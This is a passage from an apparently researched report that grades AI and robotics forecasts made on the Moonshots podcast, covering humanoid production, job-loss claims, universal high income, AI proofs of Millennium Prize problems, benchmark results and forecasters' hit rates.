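| 100 percent | 690 million |
| 139 percent | 10 billion |

For now, the number of humanoids is growing faster than the required 139 percent a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, which would more than triple the total number of humanoids in a year. Tripling is easy while the total is small, but at a steady 139 percent, factories would have to make 5.8 billion humanoids in 2040 alone, more than sixty times the number of cars and trucks the world now makes in a year. If production leveled off earlier, it would still have to average a billion a year from 2031.

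Musk's answer is that Optimus robots will build more Optimus robots, though he conceded that this isn't happening yet. This claim is separate from the triple exponential because it concerns the number of robots, not how useful each one is.

Musk's own figures for Tesla allow a rough test of whether the number of robots could multiply by 2.4 each year, which would require every existing robot to build 1.4 more. In episode 239 he said that about 100,000 people worked in Tesla's factories and perhaps one or two million at its suppliers. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.9 million a year at that rate, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. That comes to between 0.9 and 1.8 cars per worker per year. If a humanoid takes about as much labor to build as a car, and a robot works as well as a person, 1.4 robots a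 year is feasible.

This makes the forecast less absurd than it sounds. But Musk has to assume that every robot would be as capable as a factory worker and would only build other robots, leaving none for surgery. The robots would also need materials. Musk said in October that Optimus has around 10,000 parts and that output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain.

### What humanoids were doing in 2026

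Most of the humanoids sold so far are Chinese. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, including about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. The fifth-largest maker, Leju Robotics, shipped 650. Tesla and its American competitors Figure and 1X are not in the top five, so each shipped fewer than that.

More than 60 percent of these robots went into entertainment, research and producing training data. About 19 percent went into service and guidance, including work in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Many humanoids are also small. Of the 5,200 that IDC says AgiBot shipped in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size.

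Some humanoid robots do real factory work. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and Figure reported in 2025 that its robots had spent months loading metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. But shipment counts don't show whether a robot works by itself or is remotely controlled by a person. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that companies showed videos of robots handling objects autonomously, but that people remotely operated the robots in every live demonstration of the same skill. People also often operate the robots that produce training data, because AI learns from the operators' movements.

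Diamandis's forecast about homes will probably come true only in the literal sense that customers will have humanoids at home, while partly paying for a person to do the chores remotely. Counterpoint Research's categories leave less than 3 percent of shipments for all other uses, so at most about 660 of the robots shipped in the first half of the year could have gone to ordinary households. 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, in October 2025, and planned to have its staff steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Brooks says that all the companies' plans for homes involved such remote operation.

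### Brooks's predictions for 2036

Brooks predicts that through January 1, 2036, the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic" next to human hands. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe to be near people through that date unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanical systems.

He argues that companies trying to make robots dexterous are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. Their robots mostly use a slow pinch grip, whereas people can pick up things they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand. He also argues that heavy robots are dangerous when they fall. An emergency stop button, which factory robots must have, cuts the power and may cause a fall. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. Care of the elderly is one of the main arguments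 for giving robots a human shape.

Brooks has more relevant experience than anyone on the *Moonshots* panel. His previous company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also has a commercial interest because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. He publicly reviews his predictions every January and thinks the ones he made in 2018 were slightly too optimistic overall.

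Brooks's dexterity prediction is still hard to grade because "pathetic" is subjective, and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and remain pathetic. Musk's surgery forecast is much easier to check, and a robot that beat the best surgeons by the end of 2029 would plainly refute Brooks's prediction.

Brooks also predicted that companies would put wheels on their robots, give some of them simple grippers, and keep calling them humanoids. Companies have started doing this. Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint Research's count, launched a two-armed robot on wheels in January 2026. Anyone who checks the forecast of 10 billion in 2040 will have to decide whether such machines count as humanoids.

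### Musk's forecast for office jobs

Musk expects office workers to lose their jobs before manual workers do, because AI can already type and click but needs a robot to move things. In episode 220 he said that current AI could do "probably half or more" of white-collar jobs. He argued that people still have those jobs because companies don't change until a competitor that uses more AI forces them to.

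He compared this to the human computers who once filled whole office buildings doing arithmetic. A laptop with a spreadsheet now outperforms all of them, and a spreadsheet in which a person calculated even a few cells by hand couldn't compete with a fully automated one. He thinks companies that are entirely AI will likewise "demolish" those that aren't.

The comparison works less well for his claim about today's jobs. If one manual cell spoils the spreadsheet, then AI that can do most of a job but not all of it still needs a person, and the company gets only part of the benefit. The inertia argument is also difficult to test, since it accounts for the lack of change so far but includes no date by which change must come. A better test would be whether companies with almost no staff take customers from ordinary ones. Tesla isn't trying to become such a company; in March 2026 Musk said that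 it planned no layoffs and would increase its headcount, while output per person became very high.

Some summaries also credit Musk with forecasting massive disruption to office work within three to seven years. One is the machine-made summary in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets* (2026). That time frame came from Diamandis, who said this period worried him more than the long run. Musk agreed that the transition would be "bumpy" and predicted social unrest and immense prosperity at the same time.

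Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter". Fortune (2026) pointed out that nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. His own forecast is also a reason to save. In March he put the chance of a great future at about 80 percent, which leaves about a 20 percent chance of something worse. Giving up a little spending to build savings that turn out to be unnecessary is a much smaller loss than being poor in old age without them.

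### Where the 57 percent comes from

Episode 212, from December 2025, has "57% Job Automation Risk" in its title. The episode description gives no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from a report published a week before the recording by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm.

McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American work hours. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* attributes 44 percent to AI agents and 13 percent to robots, provided that companies redesign how they work. Lichtenberg (2025) explains in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job* that the estimate measures technical potential and is not a forecast of job losses. For example, if AI could do 57 percent of the hours in every job, it still couldn't do all of any job. The episode's title presents a share of work hours as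 a risk of unemployment, and Musk's phrase "half or more" of jobs could cause the same confusion.

### What studies of employment have found

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment after the spread of generative AI in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. This difference makes sense if AI does the routine tasks firms used to give to beginners. Technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom, but the decline remained when the economists controlled for shocks to individual firms.

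Other studies found little or no effect on the labor market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the American labor market as a whole had shown no discernible disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release.

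These findings are compatible, because young people in exposed occupations are a small share of all workers, and a fall in their hiring could easily be too small to notice in a national average. They suggest that by 2025 AI had made it harder to start some careers but had not yet put large numbers of people out of work. They don't test Musk's forecast for the years ahead, because they mostly describe chatbots that helped with single tasks, and the agents of 2026 can do much longer tasks.

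### Universal high income

If AI and robots took most jobs, people would need another way to get what they want. Musk's answer is "universal high income", a future in which goods and services are so cheap that everyone can have whatever they like. He admitted in episode 220 that he hadn't worked out how to get there.

His best guess was that prices would fall. The price level is roughly the amount of money people spend divided by the amount there is to buy. In March Musk forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, or 26 percent a year. If output grew that much and spending stayed the same, prices would fall by 90 percent.

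Diamandis pointed out that if companies can produce everything without paying workers, "someone needs to be buying it", and that person needs money. He asked whether governments would tax the companies' profits and hand out the proceeds. Musk replied with his advice about retirement saving, which didn't answer the question. Low prices help people who have some income, but somebody with no wages or savings can't buy a house even at 90 percent off. Well-placed land would also stay scarce, however many robots could build on it.

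The owners of the robots could buy much of the output themselves, or use it to build more robots and data centers, so the economy wouldn't necessarily run out of customers. The danger is that everyone else would have no claim on that output.

Later in the episode Musk suggested that governments could issue money to everybody, and he returned to the idea in March. This answers Diamandis. If output grows tenfold, a government can create a lot of money and give it away without raising prices, because there is more to buy. It is still redistribution, since the recipients get a share of what the owners' machines produce, and a government would have to choose to do it.

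It also works only once the extra output exists. In March Diamandis spoke of two to five years of civil unrest before prices fell far enough, with "a lot of COVID like checks" in the meantime. Governments would have to pay for those checks through taxes, borrowing or inflation, as they do now.

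## The panel's December 2025 forecasts for 2026

In episode 217 of *Moonshots*, from December 19, 2025, Diamandis, Wissner-Gross, Blundin, Ismail and Mostaque each made two forecasts for 2026. These are easier to check than most forecasts on the show, whose dates are still years away. The table lists twelve entries because one of Wissner-Gross's forecasts covered three separate tests. "Open" means the deadline hasn't passed or the outcome is unconfirmed.

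| Speaker | Forecast for 2026 | What would settle it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wissner-Gross | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | A correct proof | Met |
| Wissner-Gross | AI passes 40 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 | A published score | Met (97.6 percent) |
| Wissner-Gross | AI passes 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam | A published score | Open (74.2 percent) |
| Wissner-Gross | AI passes 90 percent on GDPval | A published score | Open (unconfirmed) |
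| Diamandis | Blue Origin beats SpaceX to a Moon landing | The first landing | Open (unconfirmed) |
| Diamandis | Autonomous humanoid robots enter homes | Robots doing chores without a remote operator | Open (partly met at best) |
| Blundin | Lower-precision arithmetic lets AI models scale a hundredfold | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| Blundin | A new three- or four-letter acronym creates young billionaires | No agreed measure | Too vague |
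| Ismail | Companies rebuild themselves around AI instead of digitizing old processes | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| Ismail | Autonomous robots become mainstream in the workforce | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| Mostaque | People can't tell an AI coworker from a human on a video call | A blind trial with agreed rules | Too vague |
| Mostaque | AI chief executives become billionaires within 18 months | An AI running a billion-dollar company, on one reading | Open until June 2027 |

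### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by December 2025. Wissner-Gross forecast that AI would solve another within a year. He named the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as candidates, and AI solved both.

It was a bold forecast. Shortly before the episode, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that people or AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem in September 2031. In mid-2025 the probability on a play-money prediction market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, was 31 percent, or about 7 percent for 2026 if spread evenly over the remaining four and a half years.

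OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the first solution, a proof by an internal AI system, on September 8, 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into a new solution with a singularity. But the force pushing the fluid in their construction wasn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way around this in 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check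 every step. The Clay institute requires a proof of any one of four versions of the problem. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's system proved two of them, and the company won't claim the prize.

Wissner-Gross had mentioned a Google DeepMind team working on the problem. Days before the episode, another market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, stood at 22 percent. He was right about the event, though a different company achieved it first.

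The credit is in dispute. OpenAI started work after hearing rumors about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used AI from both companies to solve closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it concedes that its models may have learned something from anonymized records of how the two men used its products. The dispute has little bearing on the forecast, since both teams relied on AI.

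### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½ (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If this is true, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by no more than roughly √*x* × log *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

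On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. He said he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A specialist therefore contributed more directly to this proof than to OpenAI's, which agents found largely by themselves after people gave them the problem.

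Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules. A proof can still mislead people if the code proves something other than the intended theorem, includes an unproved assumption or exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled these out within a day:

1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
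2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that in his own checks all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Rubinstein also checked the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function, and a shortened proof of 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25.

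Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but are still trying to understand how it works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

The forecast came true in the ordinary sense of the words, but it would fail a stricter criterion. A separate Metaculus question, with a median forecast of June 2035, required an AI "operating independently" to solve a Millennium Prize problem and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof probably disqualifies that proof, and OpenAI's proof would still need to be published in a journal. The Clay institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait, so nobody could have won the prize in 2026 for a proof found that year.

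### The benchmark forecasts

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch's revision would have mattered if the score had been close to 40 percent, but it was more than twice that, so Wissner-Gross's forecast was far too cautious.

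His forecast for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, came much closer to being met. The best models scored a little over 45 percent when he made it and were still at about that level in February. Video Highlight's *Top AI News*, a machine-made summary of episode 231, lists a score of 48.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. That is about 20 questions short of the 75 percent threshold, and no higher score is confirmed. A judge would also have to decide whether tools are allowed and whether a newer, corrected set of 1,000 questions counts.

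GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When Wissner-Gross made his forecast, the best score was 70.9 percent, from GPT-5.2. Two equally skilled people would each win or tie slightly more than half the time, so AI was already ahead of the experts on these tasks. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so passing 90 percent wouldn't mean that AI could do 90 percent of office jobs.

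### Forecasts that are hard to score

Blundin's forecast of hundredfold scaling depends on storing the numbers inside an AI model less precisely. He expected progress to come from China, where a shortage of advanced chips gives engineers a reason to economize. Models commonly use 16 bits for each number. At four bits, a model four times as large fits in the same memory. "Ternary" numbers, which can take only three values, need about 1.6 bits and allow a tenfold increase. Even one bit per number would allow only a sixteenfold increase, so lower precision can't fit a model a hundred times larger in the same memory.

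It could in principle make them a hundred times faster or cheaper to run, because simpler numbers also need simpler circuits. But this would require new chips, which usually take more than a year to design and manufacture. The forecast is too vague to score unless Blundin specifies whether he means size, speed or cost.

His forecast about acronyms was almost certain to come true, because AI researchers coin acronyms all the time and investors were already making young founders rich. He based it on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a training method that made fortunes for young founders who supplied the feedback.

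Ismail expected companies to rebuild themselves around AI with a tenth or a twentieth of the staff. He advises companies on this kind of change, so he is forecasting demand for his own services. His forecast didn't require every company to do it, but the evidence from the show itself is discouraging. According to the notes for episode 284, in Moonshots (2026), only 4 percent of companies were cutting jobs because of AI, while his forecast requires some companies to cut at least 90 percent of theirs. His forecast about robots in the workforce was already true if ordinary factory robots count, and looks wrong if only humanoids do.

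Mostaque's video-call test has the same problem. In early 2024, fraudsters used fake colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into paying about $25 million. If fooling one person on one call is enough, AI had nearly passed before he made the forecast, though people were directing the fraud. If the AI has to work with somebody for weeks without being suspected, it also has to do the job, which is much harder than looking human.

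His other forecast, about AI chief executives, isn't due until June 2027. AI can't legally own a fortune, so he presumably meant AI that runs a billion-dollar company. According to StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives*, a panelist on episode 230 in February 2026 thought such a company probably already existed. No one can check that claim without the company's name. The AI managers that Wiblin reviewed in July were still struggling to run a café and a shop.

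### How the hit rate depends on the counting

Two of the twelve forecasts have clearly come true and none has definitely failed, which allows for very different hit rates.

| Way of counting | Hits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled forecasts only | 2 of 2 | 100 percent |
| All twelve, with vague ones as hits and open ones as misses | 7 of 12 | 58 percent |
| Clear forecasts due by the end of 2026, with half credit for near misses | 3 of 6 | 50 percent |
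| Clear forecasts due by the end of 2026, with open ones as misses | 2 of 6 | 33 percent |
| All twelve, with vague and open ones as misses | 2 of 12 | 17 percent |

The forecasts about Humanity's Last Exam and robots in homes each get half credit. The fairest figures are those for the six clear forecasts, and they could still rise if any of the open ones come true by December 31. Wissner-Gross made four of the six and Diamandis made two. Blundin, Ismail and Mostaque made no forecast that anyone could grade at the end of the year, so a single hit rate for the panel would give them credit for what Wissner-Gross forecast about mathematics.

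*Moonshots* doesn't seem to have reviewed the set of forecasts in the weeks after the first big success. The notes for its episodes from late August to mid-September 2026 don't mention a review. The panel recorded episode 287 on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement and covered the result, but the episode's notes don't connect it to Wissner-Gross's forecast. The show does advertise some successes. The title of episode 282 includes "Elon's 100X Prediction Lands", a reference to Musk's forecast of a hundredfold gain in intelligence.

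### Forecasters who publish their grades

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey from the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends each edition with about ten forecasts and grades them a year later. Each forecast names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the team never edits the wording afterward. The report graded its own 2025 forecasts as 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, which is 20 percent counting only full hits and 45 percent with half credit for partials. The *Moonshots* panel's clear forecasts scored 33 and 50 percent on the same measures, but both sets are too small for the difference to mean much.

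The report's longer record, 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, is more informative. Of these, 48 percent were full hits, and the score rises to 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The report's authors have been better at forecasting research than hardware or investment, and they say most of their misses were about timing. They say their worst recent miss was forecasting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Like Kurzweil, they grade themselves, but they publish a reason for every verdict so that readers can object.

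A hit rate also depends on how difficult the forecasts were, so it helps to attach probabilities. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

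By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a passable visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, AI had managed only the mathematics paper, and only "in spirit", because it could find publishable results but might not be able to explain them well enough for a journal. AI had therefore done three easier tasks and one harder one with more than four months left, which is close to what the probabilities implied. The author still concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

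The same post points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Both of the panel's clear hits were in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while many of its forecasts about companies and coworkers were too vague to grade. So the panel's score on its clear forecasts probably overstates how good its judgment is about the rest of the economy.

Forecasters sometimes rate their own records lower than their audiences do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that he "did very badly" with the AI predictions he had made a year earlier on another podcast, whose hosts invited him back to make more.
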